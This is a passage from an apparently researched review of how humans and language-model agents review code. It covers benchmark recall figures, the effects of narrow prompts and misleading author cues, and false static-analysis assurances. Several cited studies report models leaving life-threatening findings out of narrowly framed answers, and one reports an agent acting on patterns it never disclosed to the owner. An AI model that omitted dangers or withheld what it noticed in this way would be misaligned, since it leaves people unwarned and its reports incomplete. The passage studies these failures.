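If working memory limits reviewers, those with more of it should find more defects. Baum and colleagues tested reviewers' working memory by having them memorise letters while doing arithmetic. Scores correlated weakly with the number of delocalised defects found, meaning those that span several places in the code (0.24, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and hardly at all with the number of other defects found. Time spent on the review correlated more strongly with delocalised defects found (0.44). A good memory may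 help reviewers find these defects, but taking longer seems to matter more. The extra time may not be the cause, though, since people who are finding defects may be more willing to keep reading.

Review tools could reduce the load by showing related pieces of code next to each other. To test this, Baum and colleagues arranged the same changes in orders that their theory predicted would be good or bad. When each file's contents stayed together, reviewers found a median of 8.7 defects per hour with the good order and 5.5 with the bad one. When pieces of different files could be mixed, the averages were 9.4 and 9.8. None of the differences was statistically significant. However, the researchers had planned for at least 60 participants and had to divide the 50 they got among three comparisons, so they could have missed a useful benefit.

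Another common recommendation is to split a change that does several things. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2018) asked 28 developers and students to review about 100 lines of changes to a computer game. The changes added a new behaviour for an enemy character and reorganised some existing code. Half the participants received all the changes in one pull request, and the others received two pull requests, one for each purpose.

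| | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14 | 14 |
| Defects found, of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Other improvements suggested | 7 | 19 |
| Median review time | 831 seconds | 759 seconds |

Only the drop in false alarms was statistically significant. Splitting the change apparently helped people avoid misunderstanding it but didn't help them find more defects. But the participants reviewed the same code either way, and there wasn't much of it, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of splitting a 1,000-line change or spreading its parts over several days.

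A file's position in the list also matters. GitHub normally lists files alphabetically. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan et al., 2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files listed earlier received more comments, even after accounting for factors such as the number of lines added. In an experiment from the same paper, 106 participants reviewed a change with two defects in different files. For one defect, moving its file from first to last cut the odds of finding it by 64%. If 50% of reviewers would find that defect in the first file, about 26% would find it in the last. Position made no difference for the other defect.

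This is strong evidence that the arrangement of a review can make reviewers miss a defect, though it doesn't show why. Reviewers might stop early, or they might be tired or have too much in mind by the time they reach the last file. In any case, a file's name is a poor basis for deciding how much attention it gets.

### How much more there is to review

AI coding tools have increased the size and number of changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that significant lines per change submitted by people at Meta rose by 105.9% in a year. The number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and the paper attributes over 80% of that rise to AI agents. Multiplying the two increases gives roughly three times as much code per developer. Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

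Other companies report growth too. DX, which sells software for measuring developers' productivity, reports in *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* that the median pull request among its customers grew 64%, from 44 lines in June 2025 to 72 in June 2026. That is less than the near doubling in the title. *Scaling Code Reviews*, by Appajodu and Boyapati, reports that the volume of code at Salesforce grew by about 30% and that pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. People missed much more in Baum's larger changes, so growth of this kind is a good reason to expect lower recall.

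*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company where management had set a target of doubling merged pull requests. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without commenting.

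An approval without a comment may be the right response to a good change, so these figures do not prove that people missed more. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But He and colleagues point out that reversals are a crude measure, and a subtle security flaw could stay in the code for years without causing one.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company, conducted in July and August 2026. Compared with before AI-assisted coding, 47% said they more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said they did so less often. Reviewing left 56% feeling more mentally drained than before, while 24% disagreed. These answers fit a heavier load and more fatigue, but they are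 self-reports, and only 9% of those invited took part.

Adding an AI reviewer does not necessarily reduce human reviewers' work. After project maintainers adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, they reviewed about 10% more pull requests and wrote about 14% more comments on each, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026). In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for review found it slightly harder to keep up than those who didn't, though they may have turned to AI because they were already overloaded.

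### Code labelled as model-written

Knowing that a model wrote the code could make reviewers more careful or more careless. Khojah and colleagues tested this with human-written code, some of which they falsely labelled as AI-generated. Different participants saw the same code with and without the label, so any difference came from what they believed about who wrote it.

Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The increase was negligible for short, simple pieces but reached about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a 25-line section. Several participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. But their eyes moved across it in steps of the same length as before, which suggests they did not read it in finer detail. Khojah and colleagues treat this as a sign that thoroughness did not change. That may be too strict, because someone who spends longer on each line could be thinking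 harder about it. The researchers planted faults but did not count how many of them participants found, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped.

The label named the author and also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Of the 32 participants, 14 used the prompt in their review, some to check whether the code did what it asked. Part of the extra time may have come from this comparison.

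For now, an AI label seems to attract attention, the opposite of habituation. But two of the four files in the experiment carried one, so the label still distinguished some code from the rest. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests were eventually AI-authored. A label on nearly every pull request gives reviewers little reason to look harder, and research on security warnings suggests they would soon stop noticing it.

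### When errors become rarer

AI-written code could make defects more or less common. If models introduce more defects, reviewers will see them more often and may become more willing to report them. If models make fewer mistakes, or automated checks remove the obvious ones first, the remaining defects will be rare and reviewers will tend to miss a larger share of them. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 40% of developers said they now see subtly incorrect code more often, and 26% said less often. When asked about the same kinds of mistake recurring across pull requests, 24% said they see this more often and 32% said less often. These answers would fit a shift from familiar errors to less obvious ones, but they don't establish whether defects have become rarer overall.

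Code review experiments are poorly suited to testing whether the prevalence effect applies to code, because they put many defects into little code. One participant in the study by Baum and colleagues said, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad". If the effect does apply, such experiments overstate how many defects the same people would catch in ordinary work.

Rarity also creates a problem of motivation. In *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors of operations, information and decisions at the Wharton School, argue that it costs more to keep people vigilant as an AI system's errors become rarer. A simplified example shows why. Suppose a proper check takes effort that the reviewer values at $10 and catches every error. The employer cannot see whether the reviewer made the check, and can only pay a bonus if no error gets through. A reviewer who skips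 the check saves $10 and loses the bonus only if the change contained an error. If *p* is the chance of an error, checking is worthwhile when

*p* × bonus ≥ $10.

The bonus must be at least $100 when one change in ten contains an error, and at least $10,000 when one in a thousand does. In the second case, the employer will have to pay it nearly every time. At some point an employer may prefer to accept the errors, which is a serious problem if one could cause great harm.

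This argument would apply even to a reviewer with unlimited attention. It assumes that employers cannot observe effort and that reviewers care only about pay and effort. In practice, employers can partly judge effort from comments and reading time and can test it with seeded defects, and many developers take pride in their work or will have to repair whatever they let through. These factors make vigilance easier to encourage, but a reviewer who has found nothing wrong in hundreds of changes still has less reason to read the next one closely.

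## How instructions and surrounding text mislead model reviewers

The text a language model receives explains far more of what it misses than fatigue or habituation, because the model normally starts each review with no memory of the harmless changes that came before. Besides the code, that text includes instructions on what to look for, the author's description, comments in the code and often the results of automated checks. Experiments from 2026 show two ways this text can lead to misses. A narrow instruction can make a model leave out a danger it would otherwise report, and a model can treat a claim about the code as evidence about the code.

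### Dangers left out of a narrow answer

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, demonstrated the first effect with 64 short radiology texts. Each text combined one of eight descriptions of a lung nodule with one of eight unrelated, life-threatening findings, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air compresses the heart and lungs. Shin gave the texts to four models with three different instructions. The focused instruction was to work up the nodule in detail, the strict one was to report only the nodule and not mention anything else, and the open one was to report all clinically significant findings. The table shows the share of texts in which each model reported the life-threatening finding.

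| Model | Focused | Strict | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.00 | about 1.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.09 | 0.00 | about 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.48 | 0.00 | about 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.00 | about 1.00 |

To separate omission from inability, Shin compares each model with itself on the same text. Let *R*(open) be 1 if the model reports the danger under the open instruction and 0 if it doesn't, and let *R*(task) be the same for a narrower instruction. The gap for that text is

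*gap* = *R*(open) − *R*(task).

Shin averages this over only the texts where *R*(open) is 1. The result is the share of reportable dangers that the narrower instruction kept out of the answer, which was 0.92 for GPT-4o. Because the average excludes texts where the model missed the danger under the open instruction, it can never be negative, and even a model that mentioned dangers at random would show a gap. This exclusion has little effect here because the models reported nearly all the dangers when asked openly.

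How narrow the answer is seems to matter more than the amount of work. In a follow-up with 24 of the texts, adding one question about the nodule to a neutral request cut the rate of reporting the danger from 100% to almost zero, and the average answer shrank from 1,770 characters to 189. Adding two more questions made the answers longer again, and Claude Haiku 4.5 then mentioned the danger in 88% of the texts, but the OpenAI models still never did.

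The models left out fewer of the more obvious dangers. When asked only for the status of the vehicle ahead in 36 driving texts, the four models still mentioned hazards such as a child entering the road in 58% to 97% of cases. Newer models did not reliably do better. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out nearly all the radiology dangers under both narrow instructions, although only nine pairs of GPT-5 answers were usable for the focused instruction. Claude Opus 4.8 reported 83% to 96% of them, even though the strict instruction told it not to.

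Shin tested a second pass as a remedy. GPT-4o mini wrote focused reports on 24 texts, each containing one plain danger, and omitted the danger every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received each text and report, with an instruction to flag any critical finding the report had left out, and it restored all 24. On 24 similar texts without a danger, it raised three false alerts, none of which invented an acute finding. This was a fairly easy test, because an open instruction nearly always brings out dangers this plain. In code, a second pass could restore only what an open review can find, and the best agent that Yang and colleagues tested missed about a fifth of the bugs that people had caught before merging.

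Shin's study has other limits. It has one author, its texts come from templates, and most of the models it tested were old when it was published. The judges were two language models that read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer, so a danger mentioned later counted as omitted. In a rerun three weeks later with full answers, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reported the danger in about 0.20 of the texts. The gap was still large, but the figure of 0.08 probably overstates it.

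None of the texts contained code, either. The closest evidence from code review comes from a milder change of instruction. Yang and colleagues compared their standard prompt, which asked only for important findings, with one that asked for comprehensive findings. For bugs that people had caught before merging, the comprehensive prompt raised recall in the top five findings from 70.0% to 75.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 65.6% to 71.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but barely changed it for Claude Opus 5. Both prompts asked for bugs in general. Asking an agent only whether a database migration is correct is more like Shin's focused request, and could lower recall much more.

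### Is the model only obeying?

Shin answers the objection that a model that discusses only the nodule is doing what the user asked, and so isn't blind, by noting that the people who missed the gorilla were also following an instruction, to count passes. On this view, an instruction is how a task narrows attention in both people and models. The open condition serves as a control, showing that the model could have reported the danger.

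The reply works better for the focused instruction than for the strict one. Nobody told viewers in the gorilla experiment to keep quiet about other things they saw, and experimenters asked them afterwards whether they had noticed anything. Shin's strict instruction prohibits the report that the experiment counts, so a rate of zero shows little more than that the models obeyed. The focused instruction has no such prohibition, and a radiologist who reported the nodule but left out a collapsing lung could hardly defend the omission by citing the wording of the request. But Shin did not ask the models afterwards what else the text contained, so the experiment shows only that they left something out of their reports. Shin therefore attributes the effect to reporting rather than perception.

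The omission does the same harm to a patient, or to the users of faulty software, either way. Shin adds that the better a model follows a badly chosen instruction, the more completely it leaves out the danger.

A November 2026 experiment, *Beyond the Task* (Rahman, Zhang and colleagues), removed the prohibition and added questions afterwards. Four agents each controlled a simulated home robot and saw the house only through its camera. In each run, the agent carried out 24 requests, such as fetching the owner's keys, while a hazard like a puddle spreading towards a power strip grew in the background. The agents could message the owner at any time, and had to describe what they were doing and why before each action.

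The agents warned the owner in one of 60 standard episodes with a growing hazard. The hazard was in the camera's view during 51% to 81% of the requests, depending on the agent. When the researchers gave the same models pictures of the hazard in time order, with no other task, every model identified the growth in every trial. That test was easier, though, because the evidence was side by side instead of scattered over hundreds of steps.

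The agents also used information they did not report. In some episodes, an arrow on the floor pointed to the room with the requested item. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol went to the right room first 23 percentage points more often when the arrow or a similar cue was reliable, but it stated the rule in only 7% of episodes and never told the owner. Its handover notes mentioned only 2% of the planted patterns, but it later recognised 84% of them on a checklist, so it still had access to much of what its reports left out. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised only 24%, so it may have failed to connect or retain the evidence.

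Adding one sentence that asked the agents to mention any pattern or anything unusual helped, but it helped least with the hazards. Hazard warnings rose to between 0% and 33% of episodes. The request also led to more false reports. In control episodes with the patterns removed, Claude Opus 5.5 claimed a pattern in 79% of episodes, up from 33%, and the other three agents' rates rose by 11 to 13 percentage points. A general instruction to report anything odd is therefore a weak substitute for naming the danger.

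### Author, purpose and earlier verdicts

Reviewers usually know who wrote a change, why they are reviewing it and whether it has passed earlier checks, none of which affects what the code does. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured how much such information changes a model's verdict. They gave eight models 435 C and C++ functions with a known vulnerability, along with the repaired version of each, and asked whether each version was safe or vulnerable. They kept the code the same and varied one or two sentences placed before it.

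The last column below shows recall with the alarming wording minus recall with the reassuring wording, in percentage points. It gives the lowest and highest differences among the eight models.

| What changed | Reassuring | Alarming | Difference in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's position | Principal security engineer | New junior developer | −4.4 to +23.5 |
| Author's record | Long-time contributor | First-time contributor | −0.4 to +45.9 |
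| Stakes | Benefit of recognising safe code | Cost of missing a vulnerability | +13.6 to +36.3 |
| Task | Verify that code follows guidelines | Identify violations of guidelines | +5.6 to +30.4 |
| Earlier verdict | Safe | Vulnerable | −9.4 to +40.9 |
| Earlier checks | Passed | Did not pass | −0.5 to +21.6 |

The wording of the task and its stakes had the most consistent effect, moving every model in the same direction. Reminding the model that recognising safe code avoids delays lowered recall by an average of 25 points compared with a neutral request, while reminding it of the cost of a breach made almost no difference. Asking the model to find violations raised recall by 16 points, while asking it to verify compliance lowered recall by 3.5. Teams choose such wording themselves, often without considering that it affects how many vulnerabilities the reviewer reports.

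The author's reputation strongly affected the five open models but had little effect on the three commercial ones. GPT-5.2 even found slightly more vulnerabilities when told that a security expert had written the code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no overall change, as its verdict shifted one way on 12 vulnerabilities and the other way on 15. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposite biases that cancel out, but 27 changes among 435 functions could also be ordinary variation between runs. But Claude's recall was 28 points higher when it was given an earlier verdict of "vulnerable" than when it was given one of "safe".

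Across 48 comparisons, each extra point of recall came with 0.99 extra points of false alarms on repaired functions, so the higher recall was not useful. In signal detection terms, the sentences changed the models' bias towards answering "vulnerable" but barely changed their sensitivity. The drivers who reported fewer hazards when hazards were rare showed the same kind of shift in bias.

However, these models had little sensitivity to lose. With equal numbers of vulnerable and repaired functions, the share of "vulnerable" verdicts that are right is

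precision = recall ÷ (recall + false-alarm rate),

and it stayed between 0.49 and 0.55. Even at 0.55, a model flags vulnerable functions only 1.2 times as often as repaired ones. The experiment could have revealed a cue that made the models more discerning, and none did so to any useful extent. It could hardly have revealed one that made a good reviewer worse. The models also had to explain each verdict in at most ten words and saw a single function without the rest of its project, which may have held down their performance.

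Some of the added recall came from calling functions vulnerable without correctly identifying the fault. Shahriar and colleagues examined nine vulnerable functions that GPT-5.2 had called safe until the prompt credited them to the security expert. The model then called all nine vulnerable, but identified the actual fault in only two and part of it in two more. In one case, duplicate names could crash the program, but the model reported a nonexistent memory problem. A developer who received that comment would probably dismiss it and leave the fault in place.

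New developers do make more mistakes, and a failed check is a reason for suspicion, so the models may have been reasonable to respond to these cues. Shahriar and colleagues argue that a good reason to look harder should not produce more false alarms on repaired code. That is fair if the cue leads to closer reading, but a reviewer who cannot tell from the code whether it is correct might sensibly go by the author's record, and would then raise more false alarms too. However, a team asks for a review to get a judgement that does not depend on the author's reputation or an earlier check. If the reviewer relies on either, the team counts the same evidence twice.

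### Assurances and alarms from analysis tools

Many teams give a model the output of static analysis, in which a program examines code without running it. This output contains specific claims that a model can check against the code, unlike a general verdict of "safe". Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether models do this. They used vulnerable functions and their repaired versions from the collection that Shahriar and colleagues used, and wrote their own analyser so that they would know which of its claims were true.

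They then introduced two kinds of false notes. A false assurance stated that a vulnerable function contained the safety check it lacked, and a false alarm stated that a repaired function still lacked the check. For example, one function used a number to access memory without checking that the number was not negative. The false assurance cited a particular line as making this check, but anyone who read that line could see that it only returned an error code.

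DeepSeek's non-reasoning model found 75% of the vulnerable functions when notes described the relevant operations accurately and 64% when notes falsely described them as safe. Unexpectedly, it correctly cleared more of the repaired functions with false alarms (79%) than with true notes (67%). After an alarm, it typically found the check at the line in question and rejected the note. After an assurance, it more often repeated the claim as fact and moved on.

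To compare models that differ in how readily they flag code, Liu and Gao measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

- assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), on vulnerable functions
- alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes), on repaired functions
- asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

For the DeepSeek model, the assurance shift was about +0.11 and the alarm shift about −0.12, an asymmetry of 0.23. If false notes only changed how readily a model flags code, the two shifts would be about equal and the asymmetry near zero. Liu and Gao chose this measure and stated their prediction before testing seven new models, and found an average asymmetry of 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). Six of the seven showed the asymmetry.

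This qualifies the conclusion of Shahriar and colleagues. A bare verdict gives a model nothing specific to check, and it seems to change how readily the model flags code. Models can check a claim about a particular line, and they do so more often when the claim reports a problem.

False assurances might be harder to refute than false alarms, because refuting one requires showing that something is absent. Liu and Gao tested this by asking the same DeepSeek model to check every claim in separate calls. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually tell that an assurance was wrong but often did not check during the review. Difficulty may still play a part, since the model refuted every false claim for 36 of the 57 vulnerable functions and 48 of the 57 repaired ones.

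Telling a model to be sceptical did not reliably help. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised detection under false assurances by 18 points on the first set of functions, but by a statistically insignificant 7 points on a second. It worked better to add a separate call that compared each note with the code, then show the reviewing call which notes the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% for the DeepSeek model, with no loss when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been chance.

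False assurances do harm, but how much is less certain. On the 300 new pairs, they lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy by only 6 points, and a later analysis of all the model's results put the loss at 8. Real tools' mistakes also differ from the invented ones, and some are harder to refute. But true notes barely improved accuracy, so a team that adds an analyser's assurances to a prompt may be taking a risk for little benefit.

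### Two cases from real projects

Yang and colleagues found similar errors when they read the records of agents reviewing real changes that contained known bugs. One change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, contained a faulty condition, the part of a program that decides whether an action happens. A code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the condition was meant to do. The condition did something else, but every model endorsed it.

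Suppose a comment says that a program retries only after a lost connection, but the condition makes it retry after every error except a lost connection. A reviewer who reads the comment first knows what the condition should do, and may check only that it mentions retries and connections. A description that repeats the claim appears to confirm the comment, but if the same person wrote both, they reflect the same mistaken belief about the code. To find the bug, the reviewer has to work out what the condition does in a particular case before comparing the result with the comment.

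The second case comes from Elasticsearch, a search engine. Claude Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked other parts of the same file against it. Inferring a project's conventions from its existing code is normally sensible, and often the only way to learn them. Here, it left the faulty line unchecked and meant that other code with the same fault would have appeared correct.

In both cases the agent read the faulty line and discussed it, so these misses resemble the radiologists' decision errors. Yang and colleagues attribute them to overtrust. They closely read only 20 tasks, chosen because agents had got different results on them, so the cases do not show how common the problem is. They also did not test whether the models would find the bug with the comment or description removed, but the controlled experiments with false assurances make their explanation plausible. An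 accurate description may also direct an agent's attention. Yang and colleagues suggest this is one reason agents find fewer bugs in bug-fixing changes, where they may check that the fix works and leave other faults unexamined.

### Comparison with a human attentional set

Instructions about one thing can make both people and models report less of another, and a different instruction can restore those reports. Hults and colleagues describe radiologists who overlooked lesions on routine brain scans, while readers told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in about 55 of the 60 patients. In Braz's study, telling developers to look for security problems tripled the share who found a planted flaw. Those developers had to identify the flaw itself, whereas the models in Shahriar's experiment got credit for any verdict of "vulnerable". The developers' gain is therefore better evidence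 of improved detection than the models' gain from being asked to look for violations.

People and models also err differently when asked directly about something they missed. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, people who had missed an object retained some information about it but tended to say they had seen nothing. Vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, can lean towards saying they saw something. *Looked but didn’t see* (Raymond, Duong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the radiologists' gorilla test on such models. Rahman and colleagues report that one of them mentioned the gorilla in only 1 of 24 runs while searching for nodules, although its model family named it every time when shown the image on its own. Leading questions then drew reports of a gorilla almost as often from videos without one as from videos with one. A model's "yes" to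 a pointed question about a defect is therefore poor evidence that the defect exists.

The causes probably differ as well. Perceptual load theory is a common explanation of the human effect. As *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* summarises it, a demanding task uses up attention and leaves little for anything else. Shin argues that language models have no such bottleneck and that the instruction narrows what they report. The follow-up experiment fits Shin's explanation better than perceptual load theory, since extra questions about the nodule made the task more demanding, yet some models' answers then included the danger again. The experiment does not prove Shin right, because answers alone cannot show whether a model registered the danger and left it out or never registered it.

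A person who reviews a change a second time will usually bring the same habits and expectations, but a model can review the whole change again with a new instruction and no trace of its first answer. That should help with omissions caused by a narrow request. It will not remove false comments or mistaken tool reports, which the model will read again unless a separate step checks them first.

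## Which bugs model reviewers read but do not catch

Agents miss bugs even when their instructions are broad and nothing around the code misleads them. The most detailed evidence comes from CRBugBench, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues published in October 2026. It has 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 more from two large codebases at one company. Each task is a real code change containing a bug that someone later found and fixed.

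### How CRBugBench finds its bugs

In half of the open-source tasks, a reviewer caught the bug before the merge. To find such bugs, Yang and colleagues started with about 1.4 million comment threads from 304,601 pull requests. They discarded comments by bots or by the change's own author, very short comments, and comments that the author rejected. They then sampled 8,639 of the remaining threads and had a language model remove those that were not about bugs, such as threads about style or naming, which left 865 bugs. The agent reviews the code as it stood when the reviewer commented.

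In the other half, the bug got past review and someone fixed it later. For each fix, the researchers used a method called SZZ, named after its inventors' initials, to find the previous change to the lines that the fix altered. If a fix in May replaces a line written in January, SZZ identifies the January change as the source of the bug. It can identify the wrong change if someone reformatted the line in between, so a language model checked whether the identified change had introduced the bug. After a further check of the bug reports, 689 bugs remained. The final benchmark has 500 tasks of each kind.

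Three models from different companies compare the agent's findings with the known bug, and a majority vote decides whether any finding matches. The researchers also judged 40 of the reviews themselves, and their agreement with the panel was 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

The tasks are a larger source of error than the judges. The researchers checked 40 tasks by hand and found that three did not contain a real bug that a reviewer could find with the available information. If the same proportion holds across all tasks, even a perfect reviewer would score about 93%, and bad tasks could account for roughly a quarter of the best agent's misses.

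### How many bugs the agents catch

The table shows how often an agent's first five findings included the known bug, for two Anthropic models released about five months apart.

| When people found the bug | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before merging | 59.1% | 79.6% |
| After merging | 36.4% | 64.2% |
| Average | 47.7% | 71.9% |

Both models did worse on the bugs found after merging, which is unsurprising because the project's own reviewers had already missed those bugs. But the newer model improved most on these bugs and found nearly two thirds of them.

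Models score much lower on benchmarks that treat every human comment as a right answer. In *SWE-PRBench* (March 2026), none of eight models found more than 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. Those models were older, which explains part of the difference, but what the benchmark counts as correct probably matters too. In that kind of test, a model that catches every bug still loses a point if it doesn't mention a variable name that the reviewer wanted changed.

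Agents performed up to 25.5% worse on the company's code than on the open-source projects. The two company codebases average more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 for the open-source projects. The company's bugs also depended more on knowledge of the project. Only 22.8% were visible in the diff itself, compared with 46.1% of the open-source bugs, but that difference explains just 20% of the performance gap. Training data may explain some of the rest, because a model could have learned about an old bug in a public project, and its fix, before reviewing the change that caused it. The company's code was not in the training data, so its results may be a better guide for other private codebases.

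The best evidence on newer models concerns security. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents SecPRBench, a benchmark of 265 changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into large projects such as the Firefox browser. Its team, which is separate from CRBugBench's, confirmed in most cases that the change had introduced the vulnerability by running an attack that failed on the code before the change, worked after it, and failed again after the repair. This is more reliable than tracing lines of code back through the project's history.

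Eight models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 each found about three in four, and the differences among them were small enough to be due to chance. These four nearly always found the vulnerabilities that most other models found. They also found about half of those that few others found, while none of the remaining four models found more than a fifth. Claude Opus 5.5 was also the judge, which could have biased the results in its favour, but it did not come first, and another model agreed with 96.9% of its verdicts.

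### Where the misses happen

In CRBugBench, six leading models opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs, reported something about that file in 80.2%, and correctly described the bug in 56.2%. They missed the bug in the other 43.8% of runs. In 4.4% they did not open the file, in 15.4% they opened it but reported nothing about it, and in 24.0% they reported something about it but did not correctly describe the bug. The table compares these results with those for the radiologists who missed lung nodules.

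| What the agent did | Share of misses | Nearest equivalent in radiology | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never opened the file | 4.4 ÷ 43.8 = 10% | Eyes never landed on the nodule | 30% |
| Opened it but reported nothing about it | 15.4 ÷ 43.8 = 35% | Looked briefly and moved on | 25% |
| Reported something about it, but not the bug | 24.0 ÷ 43.8 = 55% | Looked for a long time but did not report it | 45% |

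So in nine out of ten misses, the agent had opened the file with the bug. This test is looser than the one used for radiologists, because a file can contain thousands of lines, while a radiologist's gaze had to fall very near the nodule to count. Even agents that never opened the file may have seen the faulty lines in the diff.

The middle row looks most like inattentional blindness, but it may also include bugs that agents dismissed as too minor to report. With the comprehensive prompt from Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 found 55.2% of the post-merge bugs within its first ten findings, up from 47.8%, a gain equal to about a seventh of the bugs it had missed. The prompt may also have made it search more thoroughly, so the gain does not show how many bugs it had noticed but not reported.

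The last row also includes comments unrelated to the bug. SecPRBench found that in 68% of misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that held the vulnerability, often in the same function, but gave the wrong explanation.

One such case comes from Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code. A change made one function expect tables to be numbered in a new way, but one caller still used the old numbering, so the program could read the wrong table. A reviewer who warns that this call might go past the end of a table has picked the right line but misunderstood the bug. A developer who acts on that warning would add a range check, and the program could still read the wrong table.

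Agents can even reach the right verdict without finding the bug. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026), an agent with access to the whole repository reviewed three vulnerable changes twice each. To recognise the vulnerabilities, it had to compare the new code with similar code elsewhere in the project. It recommended blocking the change in four of the six runs but never identified the vulnerability.

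As models improve, a larger share of their misses seem to be misdiagnoses. Claude Opus 5 commented on the faulty file in 91.9% of runs and diagnosed the bug correctly in 75%, so it had commented on the right file in about two thirds of its misses. The agents are more like the security professionals who spent nearly a minute on faulty lines of C++ without working out what was wrong than the radiologists who missed the gorilla, most of whom gave no sign of having noticed anything there.

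Running the code can catch bugs that model reviewers miss when reading it. While reviewing a change to yt-dlp, a tool for downloading videos, Claude Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages and ran the new code on them. It found that the code extracted an ID from only two of the nine livestream pages tested. Other models missed this bug, which depended on what those web pages contained.

### Which changes and bugs are hardest

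Yang and colleagues estimated how each feature of a change or bug affects the odds of detection when the other features stay the same. An odds ratio below 1 means that agents are less likely to catch the bug. The last column shows the detection rate after applying each ratio to a starting rate of 60%.

| Feature | Odds ratio | 60% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Change one standard deviation longer, on a logarithmic scale | 0.59 | 47% |
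| Change mixes more kinds of content, such as code, tests and configuration | 0.80 | 54% |
| Change fixes a bug instead of adding a feature | 0.52 | 44% |
| Bug is visible in the diff | 2.62 | 80% |
| Bug is severe | 1.91 | 74% |
| Bug affects usability instead of basic function | 0.45 | 41% |

For the first row, a 60% detection rate is equivalent to odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. Multiplying by 0.59 gives odds of 0.89, or a 47% detection rate.

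Long changes are harder for agents to review, as they are for people, even though all the text can fit in the model's input at once. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2024) had already found in *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* that earlier models detected security defects more easily in shorter files. In CRBugBench, repository size made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for the other features, which suggests that small pull requests help agents even in a very large project.

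Bugs that are not visible in the diff may depend on another file, on how an outside library behaves or on what happens when the program runs. An agent can look for this information, but only if it realises it needs it. The odds ratios are associations, so splitting a large change might not raise detection as much as the table implies.

Yang and colleagues also compared agents with human reviewers. They counted a bug as caught by people if it came from a review comment and as missed if it was found after merging. People did relatively well on maintainability bugs (odds ratio 2.70) and relatively badly on reliability bugs (0.59) and severe bugs (0.45).

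The first ratio means that people's odds of catching a bug, divided by agents' odds, were 2.7 times as high for maintainability bugs as for functional ones. The ratio for severe bugs makes the same comparison with less severe ones. These ratios do not directly show which reviewer catches more bugs.

The way the benchmark chooses its bugs could also have produced this pattern. If a reviewer misses a maintainability bug, the software still works, so users seldom report the bug and the miss seldom enters the benchmark. A severe bug that gets past review is much more likely to be reported and fixed. People would therefore appear better on maintainability and worse on severe bugs even if they caught the same share of both. The result fits the large share of maintainability comments in human reviews, but it is weak evidence that people are worse than agents at finding severe bugs.

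### Rejecting correct code

Recall does not measure how often a reviewer wrongly criticises correct code. Jin and Chen (2026) measured this in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* with over 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution. They asked five models whether each solution met the written requirement. One prompt required only a yes or no, a second also required an explanation, and a third required both, plus a fix for any solution the model rejected. The table gives the share of correct solutions rejected in HumanEval, one of the three collections they used.

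| Model | Answer only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

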